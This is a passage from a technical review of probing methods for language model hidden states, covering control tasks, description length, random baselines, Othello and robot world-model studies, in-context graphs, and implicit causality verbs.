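If a language model combines information about rain from different parts of a text, the result should be in its hidden states. Attention weights show only where each head took information from. A probe tests what the hidden states contain afterwards, but a high score is easy to get and can have several causes other than a representation of the property being probed.

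### From labelled texts to a test score

*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows the usual procedure. The researchers asked whether language models represent what a user's request involves before starting to answer. One property they tested was whether the request would change something in the outside world, as booking a flight does and looking one up does not. They collected 1,600 requests with known labels, ran them through Llama 3.1 8B, and saved the hidden state of each prompt's last token at every layer. They trained a separate probe for each layer and used another 160 requests to choose the best layer. They then tested that layer's probe on 920 new requests, and it classified 99 percent of them correctly.

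Their probe was a logistic regression, which calculates

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where h is the hidden state, w and b are the learned weights and constant, and p is the estimated probability that the property is present. Training penalises large weights. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, this probe has 4,097 adjustable values.

A multilayer probe is a small neural network:

p = softmax(W₂ g(W₁ h))

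W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices, g replaces negative numbers with zero, and softmax produces a probability for each label. With 1,000 units in its middle layer, this probe has about four million adjustable values and can compute much more complicated functions of the hidden state.

### Linear or nonlinear?

Suppose a hidden state contains two numbers, a and c. The number a is 1 if the connective between two clauses is "so" and −1 if it is "because", and c is 1 if the event we are asking about is in the first clause and −1 if it is in the second.

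| Connective | Event's clause | a | c | Is the event the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| so | first | 1 | 1 | yes |
| so | second | 1 | −1 | no |
| because | first | −1 | 1 | no |
| because | second | −1 | −1 | yes |

Suppose a model stores an event's position as a and the connective as c, each either 1 or −1, and the event is the cause exactly when a × c = 1. A linear probe can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, while a small multilayer probe can classify all four. But the multilayer probe works out the cause itself, since the model has stored only the position and the connective. If the model had multiplied the two numbers and stored the result, a linear probe would have found it. The main argument for linear probes is that they can compute little themselves.

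The argument for nonlinear probes is that a model may represent a property in a form that no linear probe can read. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, point to evidence that this happens with some complex concepts. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, go further and recommend always using the most accurate probe available. They treat probing as a way to estimate the mutual information between a property T and the hidden states R, for which any probe gives a lower bound:

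I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the hidden state, and H_q(T | R) is the probe's average prediction error, measured as cross-entropy. A probe with a smaller error brings the bound closer to the true value.

The right probe depends on the question. The best-performing probe gives the closest estimate of how much information the hidden states contain. To find out whether the model has already worked out a causal relation, a limited probe is more useful, because a powerful one could work out the relation itself from a stored copy of the words. Linear probes are still common in 2026 studies, and *What are They Thinking?* (2026) limits them further by compressing the hidden states to fewer dimensions before training the probes.

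### Control tasks

Even a linear probe can learn a task that has nothing to do with what the model represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019) showed this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, so that "dog" might always count as a verb, and trained probes to predict these tags from the hidden states of ELMo, a recurrent language model. A probe can learn the tags only by recognising each word and remembering its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on real part-of-speech tagging minus its accuracy on this control task.

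| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Multilayer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Multilayer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes perform practically equally well on the real tags, but the large multilayer probe learns meaningless ones almost as well. Making the probe much smaller helped, while dropout, a popular way to discourage overfitting by randomly switching off parts of a network during training, did not reliably help.

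Suppose two probes predict a yes-or-no property, with equal numbers of yes and no examples. The first scores 97 percent on the property and 90 percent on its control task. The second scores 92 and 52 percent. The first probe can learn arbitrary labels for most words, so if the same words usually have the same label in the real data, memorisation could explain nearly all of its accuracy. The second scores barely above the 50 percent expected from guessing on its control task, so it can hardly memorise anything, and its 92 percent must come from some regularity in the hidden states. It is the better evidence despite its lower accuracy, with a selectivity of 40 points compared with 7 for the first. The hidden states behind the first probe may represent the property just as well, but we can't tell from its score.

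Pimentel and colleagues rightly object that selectivity penalises memorisation, which is a large part of knowing a language, but the control task is meant to show whether the language model or the probe did the memorising. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a harder problem, that the control score may not depend on the probe alone. Hewitt and Liang's results support this. Their linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6 percent) than on its first, but its selectivity rose from 26.0 to 31.4. They suggest that the second layer makes it harder to tell which word a hidden state belongs to. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the representation, and a low value makes the result ambiguous without showing that the property is missing.

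Researchers still use control tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds one for parts of speech in the same way, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents selectivity as a standard check. The survey goes too far in saying that high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes" the property. A probe that only detects the word "because" could do well on a causal task and badly on random labels, which would give it high selectivity.

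Some recent controls have a similar name but do not test whether a probe could have memorised the answers. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) shuffles the training labels and keeps the true labels for the test. Any probe should then score near chance, however much it can memorise, because the shuffled labels carry no information about the true ones. This control shows how high a probe can score by luck. Testing for memorisation requires random labels that stay attached to the same words in training and testing.

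Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that it is less clear what the random labels should attach to when the property belongs to a whole sentence. Jin and Rinard propose a control for cases where the experimenters know the causal process behind the text. They train a second probe to predict the values that the hidden variables would have had under different causal rules. If the first probe does better, the difference can be attributed to what the language model learned only if the alternative values are inherently no harder to predict. They state this requirement as two inequalities and prove that, when both hold, a positive difference means that the language model's representations contributed to the score.

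### Can hidden states contain more than the text?

Pimentel and colleagues also raise a more fundamental objection. A model computes its hidden states from the text and nothing else. By the data processing inequality, which also explained why a parent carries more information than a grandparent in the synthetic sequences, they cannot contain more information about any property than the text does. If no two texts produce the same hidden states, we could in principle recover the text from them, so they do not contain less either:

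I(T; hidden states) = I(T; text)

The same holds for an untrained network, as long as it also gives different texts different hidden states. It even holds for facts that a text does not state. Someone who knows medicine can tell from a sentence that mentions smoking and cancer which causes which, and mutual information does not depend on how much a reader has to know or calculate. We would therefore learn about the texts and their labels from a perfect probe, not about the model.

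The theorem is correct, but it concerns how much information there is, not how easily it can be used. In the example with "so" and "because", a layer that multiplies a by c adds no information, yet it allows a linear probe to identify the cause. *Conditional probing* (2021) measures usable information, which counts only what a specified family of probes can extract and which computation can increase. Researchers can then take the amount these probes extract from the hidden states and subtract the amount they extract from a baseline, such as vectors that represent single words without their context.

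Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT's hidden states with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. They estimated that BERT's states held more information about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. In Basque, their estimate was lower for BERT than for fastText, which their theory rules out for the true values. They attribute this to the difficulty of training good enough probes on limited data. So even their powerful probes were partly measuring how easy the information was to extract, and they recommend that future work define ease of extraction more rigorously.

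Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offer one way to do so. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends a first block of labels without compression. Both then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one, and so on. The total length is

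L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ)

where t₁ is the size of the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and the sum covers all later examples, each predicted by a probe trained on the earlier blocks.

Sending 1,000 yes-or-no labels uncompressed takes 1,000 bits. Suppose one probe learns enough from the first 100 labels to give every later label a probability of 0.9. Each later label then takes about 0.15 bits, and the total is about 237 bits. If another probe can only guess until it has seen 800 labels, and then predicts just as well, the total is about 830 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the first uses a regularity that was much easier to learn.

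Voita and Titov trained a multilayer probe on ELMo's first layer, and it reached 97.5 percent accuracy on real parts of speech and 91.9 percent on random tags. The description lengths differed much more, at 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones. At the word-embedding layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3 percent, compared with 93.7), but their description length was still longer (302 kilobits, compared with 173). Description length also ranked the tasks consistently across probe sizes, while accuracy did not. Like selectivity, however, description length can't show whether a probe has found a representation of causation or an easily learned pattern in the wording.

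### Untrained networks and word counts

Researchers once put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Their analysis found brain activity related to the photographs because it made thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar problem with probes. Its researchers trained probes on BERT's hidden states to distinguish positive from negative film reviews, then repeated the experiment on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained model, but a statistical test could not distinguish them from probes on the random copies at any layer.

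A probe on a random network can beat chance, probably because the network still gives different words different vectors. The probe can learn from its own training labels that "terrible" goes with bad reviews, even if the network has learned nothing. Beating chance is therefore weak evidence, and comparing the trained network with untrained ones is more useful. If k of N random networks score at least as high as the trained one, the p-value is (1 + k)/(N + 1), so 20 random networks are enough to get below 0.05 if none of them scores as high.

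Researchers also have to decide which weights to randomise. In another experiment from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the hidden states of Pythia-160m, a small language model. Probes on the word embeddings alone explained about 45 percent of the variation. When the researchers kept the embeddings and randomised the layers above them, the figure fell to about 38 percent by the last layer. The trained layers did significantly better than the randomised ones, so they add something beyond what the embeddings contain.

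A bag-of-words baseline directly tests how much can be predicted from wording alone. This classifier uses how often each word occurs in a text, but not word order or the model's hidden states. Choo and colleagues compared such a baseline with their probes on all three properties of a request. Across four models, the probes got all three right for 92.5 to 94.8 percent of requests. The bag-of-words classifier did so for 83 percent, and a classifier that also used short strings of characters did so for 86 percent. Most of the probes' accuracy could therefore be achieved from the text without a language model.

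The researchers then wrote 220 requests with misleading wording. One mentions a report called "Current Stock", which sounds as if the answer requires live data, although the request itself gives the number. The probes' accuracy dropped to about 60 percent, but the best text classifier reached only 39 percent. This larger gap is better evidence that the hidden states contain more than the surface cues, while the drop suggests that the probes rely on those cues too.

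### Choosing a layer and dividing the data

Probing all 32 layers of a model and reporting only the best score biases the result upward. Suppose that none of the layers contains the property and that the test has 100 yes-or-no questions. Each probe would score 50 percent on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the results were independent, the best of the 32 would score about 60 percent on average. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real bias is smaller, but it is always upward. Researchers can avoid it by choosing the layer on one set of data and reporting its score on another, as Choo and colleagues did. *LUMOS* (2026), a study of how models store knowledge, does the same.

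The test examples must also be independent of the training examples. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, probed the hidden states of models that wrote out their reasoning before answering. The states within one chain of reasoning are strongly correlated, so a random split would have put near-copies of the training examples in the test set. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore split the data by question, which kept each chain entirely in either the training set or the test set.

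They also reported ranking probability, the measure used in the time-series and TabPFN experiments, instead of plain accuracy. For Llama 3.1 8B, only about 17 percent of the states had the property they were looking for, so a probe that always predicted its absence would have been about 83 percent accurate. Guessing gives a ranking probability of 0.5 regardless of how common the property is.

### When the property is a relation

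Whether smoking causes cancer is a property of two events, so the probe needs information about both. The simplest method is to join the hidden state of a token from each event into one long vector. A linear probe then calculates

score = w₁ · h₁ + w₂ · h₂ + b

and says yes if the score is positive. This has an odd consequence. Suppose each event had the same vector in every text, and the probe correctly said yes to "smoking causes cancer" and "rain causes floods". The scores for "smoking causes floods" and "rain causes cancer" would have the same sum as the two correct ones, so at least one of them would also be positive. The probe can judge how much the first event resembles a cause and the second an effect, but not whether they belong together.

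Hidden states depend on context, so the state for "cancer" in a text about smoking may already encode the link between the two. If a linear probe rejects mismatched pairs, the model must already have combined some information about the two events. In a GPT-style model, the causal mask means this combined information can only be at the later event or after it.

A bilinear probe multiplies the two hidden states through a matrix M, with score = h₁ᵀ M h₂ + b, so it can match particular causes with particular effects. But if each hidden state has 4,096 numbers, M has almost 17 million entries, which makes memorisation much easier. Hewitt and Liang used a bilinear probe to find the word on which each word in a sentence depends grammatically. The probe was 89.0 percent accurate on this task and 82.4 percent accurate on a control task. The control task randomly assigned each word to point to itself,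 the first word or the last word of the sentence, and kept that assignment wherever the word appeared. A multilayer probe did slightly better on the control task than on the real one.

Untrained networks are also a hard baseline to beat when probing for relations. Voita and Titov tested probes that classify the relation between two marked phrases, such as "shaman" and "herbs" in a sentence about a cure, where the herbs are the instrument. The probe scored 55.8 percent on word embeddings alone, 69.1 percent on random layers, which mix in context without any training, and 75.2 percent on ELMo's trained first layer. The random layers therefore accounted for more than two-thirds of the trained layer's improvement over the embeddings.

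To test a probe for relations, researchers need to split the data by pair of events rather than by sentence. Suppose a researcher writes 20 sentences about each of 50 pairs and sets aside a random fifth of the sentences for testing. Nearly every pair in the test will also appear in training. If smoking is the cause in every sentence about smoking and cancer, the probe can get the test sentences about them right by memorizing the pair. Splitting by pair prevents this by keeping all sentences about a pair on the same side, including paraphrases and versions that mention the events in the opposite order. Choo and colleagues followed the same principle when they kept all eight requests about a scenario together. The probe can still memorize that smoking is a cause if smoking also appears in other pairs and is always the cause. Researchers can prevent this by using each event equally often as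 a cause and as an effect, or by testing only on events that never appear in training.

### What success and failure mean

Suppose a linear probe can identify the cause in new pairs of events, and its accuracy is much higher than that of the same kind of probe on a control task, a probe on untrained copies of the network, or a classifier given only the words. We can then conclude that training has made the direction of causation easy to read from the model's hidden states, at that layer and token and for texts like those in the test. In the first section's terms, the model encodes the direction of causation.

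A probe can predict a property from a model's hidden states even if the model does not use that property. Belinkov describes experiments in which researchers trained models on data where a property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' hidden states. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, treats probing mainly as a way to find where information is, and causal tests as the way to establish its function.

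A failed probe shows less than a successful one. Mehrafarin and Konstas patched hidden states from written-out reasoning into runs in which the model had to answer immediately, and trained a probe to predict which states would produce the right answer. On a set of questions that ask for causal judgements, the probe for Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.52, almost exactly chance. But when the researchers used the successful and unsuccessful states to construct a separate direction for each question, turning the model's hidden state towards that direction raised accuracy from 56 to 86 percent. The states for a single question can therefore differ in a way that affects the output, even when no linear probe trained across questions finds the difference. Because the researchers had sorted the states by checking the answers, this does not show that the model represented the correct answers internally.

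A probe's failure to recover a causal relation is more informative if the same probe, trained on the same amount of data, succeeds on a comparable property, such as which event the text mentions first. It is more informative still if nonlinear probes and probes at other layers and tokens also fail. We could then say that these probes cannot easily decode the causal relation from the hidden states, but not that the information is absent, because the whole text could in principle still be recovered from them.

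## Do models recover the hidden variables that generated their training text?

The hidden variables behind ordinary text are hard to list, let alone label for a probe. They are easier to identify in board games and simple programs. A model may receive only a list of moves, but experimenters can work out the board position after each move and test whether the model's hidden states contain it.

Such a model might represent the state of a process, its causal rules, or both. The state is the set of values the process's variables have at one moment, such as that it is raining and the sprinkler is off. The causal rules are the arrows and rules of its SCM, such as that either rain or the sprinkler wets the grass. A collection of unrelated shortcuts could produce the right state most of the time, so a probe that reads the state doesn't show that the model has learned the causal rules.

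### The Othello board

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer GPT model on 20 million games of Othello in which the players chose legal moves at random. The model received each game as a list of squares, without the board or the rules. In new games, its preferred next move was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. Memorising games can't explain this, because another copy, trained only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves, made illegal moves just 0.02 percent of the time.

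The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20 percent of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the 27 to 29 percent they got wrong on a network with random weights. Multilayer probes got only 1.7 percent wrong at the seventh layer, while their error on the random network stayed around 26 percent. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board nonlinearly.

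Linear probes had done poorly because of how the discs were labelled. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labelled each disc by whether it belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes then classified up to 99.6 percent of squares correctly, compared with about 75 percent when the labels were black and white. A disc is black if it belongs to the player to move and that player is black, or if neither is true. Colour is therefore a product of two yes-or-no facts, like the connective and the clause in the previous section's example, which a linear probe can't compute. The multilayer probes evidently computed this product. The new labels also suit the model's task, because they make the rule for a legal move the same for both players.

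Both groups then edited the hidden states. Li and colleagues picked a square and adjusted the hidden state of the last move by gradient descent until the probe predicted a different disc there, then repeated this at each later layer. Nanda and colleagues instead added the direction their linear probe had found. Both groups compared the model's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board and counted every wrongly included or missing move as an error.

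| Edit | Errors per position without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, reachable boards | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Gradient descent, unreachable boards | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Adding a direction to change a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Adding a direction to empty a square | 2.73 | 0.02 |

No sequence of legal moves leads to the unreachable boards, so the model can't have learned which moves are legal on them from any game. It had to work out those moves from the edited board, which means it uses the board as well as encoding it.

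A smaller model can encode the board without using it. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) independently found the same player-relative representation, then trained models of different depths. In a single-layer model, linear probes still classified about 90 percent of squares correctly and about 95 percent of the model's moves were legal, but editing its board representation did not change its moves appropriately. The same kind of edit did work in a model with four layers and one head per layer. Even in the eight-layer model, probes read the board almost perfectly in the last two layers, but edits there had no effect, probably because the model had already determined its moves by that point.

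Architecture doesn't seem to matter much. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including T5, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. They report that all seven learned the board layout and represented it in similar ways.

### Separating the model from the probe

The labels for an Othello probe come from the rules of Othello, so the probe could learn some of the rules from them. Testing the probe on a network with random weights only partly controls for this, because training might make the list of moves easier to read, which would help a probe reconstruct the board even if the model had not done so. Jin and Rinard use a stricter control, in which they train a second probe on labels from different causal rules. They call their method latent causal probing and apply it to a language model trained on small programs.

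Each program steers a robot around an eight-by-eight grid with five actions: move, turn right, turn left, put down a marker and pick one up. The training text shows the starting grid, the final grid, and the six to ten actions in between. In the SCM, the first grid and the actions are external inputs, and each later grid depends on the previous grid and one action. The intermediate grids are the latent variables, which determine the text but never appear in it. A model could benefit from tracking them. For example, if the robot is one square short of its destination before the last action, that action is probably "move".

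Probing then tests whether the model represents the latent variables of the SCM that generated its training data. The results are hard to interpret because the true rules, M, affect a probe's accuracy in three ways. They shape the text used to train the language model, the labels used to train the probe, and the labels used to test the probe. Only the effect through the language model's training text provides information about the language model.

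Let acc(A, B) be the accuracy of a probe when the language model learned from text generated by rules A, and the probe's labels come from rules B. To isolate the first route, we would want to know how much accuracy would fall if the language model had learned from different rules, M′, while the labels stayed the same:

acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M)

This would require training a second language model. Jin and Rinard instead keep the language model and give the second probe labels from M′. They then measure

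acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′)

This difference is a lower bound on the first difference if acc(M, M′) ≥ acc(M′, M), because it subtracts a number at least as large. A second condition, acc(M′, M′) ≥ acc(M, M), gives the same guarantee with the two sets of rules exchanged.

In the main experiment, the alternative rules reassign three actions, so that "turn right" makes the robot turn left, "turn left" makes it move, and "move" makes it turn right. If a robot facing north runs the program "turn right, move", the true rules leave it one square to the east, facing east. Under the alternative rules, it turns left and then right, ending in its original square, still facing north. Both sets of labels come from the same text, so a probe that only simulated the programs should do about equally well on either set.

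Jin and Rinard argue that the two conditions hold by symmetry, since renaming the actions turns one set of rules into the other. This argument works for a swap of two actions, but for a rotation of three, renaming turns acc(M′, M) into the accuracy for a rotation in the opposite direction, so the condition acc(M, M′) ≥ acc(M′, M) doesn't follow from symmetry alone. This flaw in the argument probably matters little, because they got nearly identical results with rules that only swap "move" and "turn left".

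The language model had 350 million parameters and was trained on a million programs. It then wrote a correct program for 92.4 percent of new pairs of grids. For probing, the researchers replaced the final grid in the text with a copy of the first, so the text no longer showed where the robot ended up. After each action, the probes predicted the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced a rock.

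The researchers also separated the latent variables according to whether the training data determine their values. The grid after eight actions is the final grid of some training programs, so the text shows what eight actions do. The grid after three actions never appears, and strange rules could fit the same text. For example, "put down a marker" might make the robot jump to a random square, and the next action might bring it back and put down the marker before doing anything else. The results for probes with one and two hidden layers were roughly:

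| Latent grids | One hidden layer: accuracy (%) | Difference from M′ (points) | Two hidden layers: accuracy (%) | Difference from M′ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 6 to 10 actions | 48 | 12 | 51 | 15 |
| After 1 to 5 or 11 to 15 actions | 52 | 4 | 58 | 7 |

Accuracy was higher in the second row, but the differences were much smaller. This is probably because a robot is still close to its starting point after one or two actions, so a probe can recover much of its position from the text under either set of rules. Without the control, we would have been wrong about which grids the model represents better.

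All the differences were positive, including the smaller ones for linear probes and those for probes trained on one group of grids and tested on the other. The language model therefore learned something about the intermediate grids that the probes did not supply. The differences are lower bounds, so a gap of 4 points means that the model contributed at least 4 points.

The difference was about zero when the alternative rules swapped left and right. The robot's path under those rules is usually a mirror image of the true path, and a probe can convert one into the other. Jin and Rinard rightly say that this doesn't undermine the positive results, but it does limit them, because we can't tell from the experiment whether the model represents a right turn as a right turn or as a left one. Unlike the Othello researchers, Jin and Rinard also did not edit the hidden states, so their results show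 that the model encodes the grids but not that it uses them.

### Graphs learned from a prompt

The models above learned one process from millions of examples, but a language model may also have to work out an unfamiliar process from a single prompt. Park and colleagues tested this in 2025 by arranging 16 unrelated words, such as "apple" and "bird", in a four-by-four grid. The prompt was a random walk that stepped from each word to a neighbour, and the model had to continue it. After about a thousand words, Llama 3.1 8B put around 90 percent of its probability on valid neighbours. The grid appeared when the researchers averaged the model's hidden states for each word and plotted the averages in two dimensions.

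In this task, the model sees the current word, which is the state of the process, but the graph that determines which words can come next is hidden. The model could continue the walk by inferring the graph or by using induction heads to copy earlier steps. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these explanations in *Belief or Circuitry?* by using two graphs, the grid and a ring of 16 words.

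They wrote 200 pairs of 1,400-word prompts. In each pair, one prompt followed the "clean" graph, the other followed the "corrupted" graph, and both ended on the same word. They then copied the clean run's hidden state at the last word into the corrupted run. The effect rose with depth, on a scale where 0 means the model's preference for the corrupted graph's neighbours is unchanged and 1 means it prefers the clean graph's neighbours as much as in the clean run. A separate score covers only clean-graph neighbours that never appeared next to the final word in the corrupted prompt, and is positive when the model favours them.

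| Layer | Overall effect | Score for neighbours unseen in the corrupted prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.60 | −2.81 |
| 26 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| 30 | 0.99 | 2.00 |

Kowalyshyn and colleagues take the unseen neighbours as evidence that the model does more than replay transitions, but those neighbours were missing only from the corrupted prompt. The clean prompt almost certainly contained them, since a walk of 1,400 words on the grid takes each of its 48 possible steps about 29 times. By layer 30 of 32, the last word's hidden state largely contains the model's next prediction, so copying that state into the corrupted run would transfer the prediction however the clean run produced it. A better test would also omit one link of the grid from the clean walk, which a model could fill in if it represented a grid but not if it only stored transitions.

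Their steering experiment avoids this problem because it doesn't copy the hidden state of a matching run. They subtracted the average hidden state in ring prompts from the average in grid prompts, and added this vector to new ring prompts. This produced 45 percent of the full shift towards the grid, compared with 2 percent for a random vector of the same length. So the model has some general signal for which graph it is following. However, the vector had much less effect on particular unseen neighbours, and Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that the model probably uses both a representation of the graph and copying.

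Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, argues that copying is enough to explain these results. Removing the 32 strongest induction heads in the same model reduced the probability it gave to valid neighbours from about 0.90 to 0.40. Removing the 32 heads that most consistently attend to the previous word reduced it to 0.30, while removing 32 random heads left it at about 0.85. The heads that attend to the previous word can also explain the grid. They mix each word's hidden state with that of the word before it, which in a random walk is always a neighbour. When Arditi took 16 random vectors and added to each the average of its neighbours, the grid appeared after a single step. By this account, the geometry is a by-product of how the model copies. Arditi acknowledges that this doesn't explain why the grid appears only late in the prompt,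 since these heads are active from the start.

A model with a usable map of the grid should be able to answer other questions with it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave four open-weight models a walk followed by examples of a new rule, such as mapping each word to the one two squares below it. On the four-by-four grid, the models got about 40 percent right at best. When the prompt listed the coordinates of every word, some scored above 75 percent, so the rule was not the main obstacle. The models also did worse at continuing the walk when a few formatting tokens separated the walk from their answer, although their hidden states showed the grid just as clearly. Lepori and colleagues call such representations largely inert.

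### Which results show rules?

The Othello edits on unreachable boards are good evidence for the rule that determines which moves are legal on a given board. They don't test the other main rule, which governs how a move changes the board, because the researchers edited the board after the last move and looked only at the next one. Nanda and colleagues came closer to testing it when they found a direction that marks which discs the latest move flipped. Subtracting that direction reduced errors from 1.69 to 0.49 per position. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, describe earlier work that found a neuron that responds to a capturing move and updates the discs on the model's board.

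These are parts of a mechanism that applies the rules, but the mechanism may combine different methods. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the model first updates the board and then derives the legal moves. However, Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the model often has the right moves at an earlier layer than the right board. As the board fills up, it becomes more likely that every empty square is a legal move, so a shortcut may be enough.

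Cao and colleagues looked for the rules more directly by training linear probes to distinguish legal moves from three kinds of illegal ones: playing on an occupied square, capturing nothing, and moving out of turn. The probes succeeded, but the model was trained to predict legal moves, so its hidden states should separate them from illegal ones whether it applies a general rule or many special cases. The researchers leave causal tests to future work.

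Fine-tuning a model on a new task may reveal more than probing it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) assign a random label, 0 or 1, to every possible state, fine-tune the model on a few examples and see how it labels the rest. If the model organises its inputs by state, it should give the same label to two sequences of moves that lead to the same board, and should often give different labels to different boards. In Othello, the models instead tended to give the same label to different boards that had the same legal next moves. A probe can't show whether a model generalises by board or by legal moves, because both may be readable from the same hidden state.

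They also trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' paths accurately, even in new solar systems. But when they fine-tuned it to predict the force on a planet, its predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity that changed with the sample of solar systems. The model had learned to predict the planets' positions without learning the law that produces them.

The robot experiment is more relevant here than an ordinary probe because it varies the rules. The model's hidden states fit grids computed with the true rules better than grids computed with rotated rules, so the model must have learned something in training about what the actions do. But a rough procedure for following the robot would be enough to produce that result, and such a procedure need not contain a separate, reusable rule for each action.

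Training on text can discourage a model from relying on direct causes. In *CausalNTP*, Arpit (2026) generated sequences from a fixed causal graph with 64 variables. Each variable's direct causes determine a value, whose sign then flips with probability 0.25. If the causes imply a value of 10, the best prediction from them alone is 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5. But if one of the variable's effects comes earlier in the text, it may show whether the sign flipped. Using the effect improves prediction, so next-token training rewards it. Transformers that Arpit trained on shuffled sequences learned to rely on effects. Those trained only on sequences in causal order did not learn to ignore effects either, and their errors rose sharply when effects came first at test time. Arpit remedied this by adding a training objective that penalises the model for changing its prediction when effects are moved in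 front of their cause.

Mohammadpour and Franke tested whether a model learns how a hidden variable is related to others. They trained 45 tiny transformers on groups of three symbols in random order, one for a common cause and two for its effects. Each effect matches the cause with a fixed probability, such as 0.8. After seeing one effect, a good predictor should give a probability of 0.8 that the cause matches it, and 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 that the other effect does. The researchers found a direction in the hidden states that represents the model's estimate of the cause. When they shifted the state along this direction, the predictions for the cause and the other effect changed together, much as Bayes' rule requires. This also worked for a set of symbols where the models had never had to infer the cause from both effects, although the models then underestimated the combined evidence.

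This goes beyond representing a state, because the model has learned how a change in one variable should affect its predictions of the others. But it doesn't establish the direction of the causal arrows. A chain from one effect through the "common cause" to the other would fit the data equally well, and the random order of the symbols provides no other evidence of direction.

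## Do hidden states encode which event causes which?

English often implies the direction of a causal relation rather than stating it. In "Sally frightened Mary because she was so terrifying", nearly everyone takes "she" to mean Sally. If "feared" replaces "frightened", they take it to mean Mary. The verb suggests whether the cause lies with the subject or the object, which linguists call implicit causality. Such verbs gave researchers an early way to compare a model's predictions about causes with the information in its hidden states. Later studies use short stories that state which event causes which, and train probes to detect the direction of causation from the hidden states.

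### Verbs that point to a cause

Davis and van Schijndel (2020), in *Discourse structure interacts with reference but not syntax in neural language models*, tested GPT-2 XL, Transformer-XL and 25 recurrent networks on 246 verbs. In an earlier experiment, people had completed openings such as "Kate accused Bill because", which gave each verb a score from 100 (the reason always concerns the subject) to −100 (always the object). "Amused" scores 67 and "applauded" −84.

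To measure the models' predictions, Davis and van Schijndel put a man and a woman in each sentence, so that "he" or "she" shows which person the reason is about. They then calculated the pronoun's surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂ p(pronoun | preceding words)

GPT-2 XL gave a higher probability (lower surprisal) to a pronoun referring to the subject after verbs like "frightened", and to one referring to the object after verbs like "feared". People show the same pattern. Transformer-XL showed the effect only for the subject, and the recurrent networks showed almost no effect.

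The hidden-state test used sentences about two people of the same gender, such as "The mother amused the girl because she", and compared the vector for "she" with the vectors for "mother" and "girl". In GPT-2 XL, "she" was slightly more similar to the subject after verbs that suggest the subject is the cause, such as "amused", from layer 15 to layer 47 of 48. There was no matching effect for the object, although the model's predictions had shown one.

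The mismatch was reversed for relative clauses. After "Anna scolded the chef of the aristocrats who", people are readier than usual for "was", because they expect to hear why she scolded the chef. They have less reason to expect an explanation after "studied with". None of the models' predictions showed this effect, but in both transformers the hidden state of "who" was more similar to that of "chef" after verbs like "scolded". Davis and van Schijndel conclude that the transformers had learned the distinction but did not use it when predicting syntax.

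A similarity measure needs no training, so it cannot memorise labels, but it does not show why two hidden states are similar. "Scolded" also changes the hidden state of "chef", since the chef is now somebody at fault, and that change alone could raise the similarity to "who". The missing effect on predictions depended on the models. Pan and Kehler (2025), in *Pragmatic Competence in LLMs*, tested similar sentences on newer models and found the human-like shift in GPT-4 and in all four Llama 3.2 models they tried, but not in GPT-2, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o.

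Pan and Kehler also tested whether models infer causes that are not stated explicitly. "Melissa detests the children who are arrogant and rude" suggests why she detests them, while "who live in La Jolla" does not. A reader who infers this reason should find the continuation ", and I don't know why" odd. The Llama models gave that continuation a lower probability after "arrogant and rude" than after "live in La Jolla", and the difference was larger with "detests" than with "babysits". GPT-2 showed neither effect.

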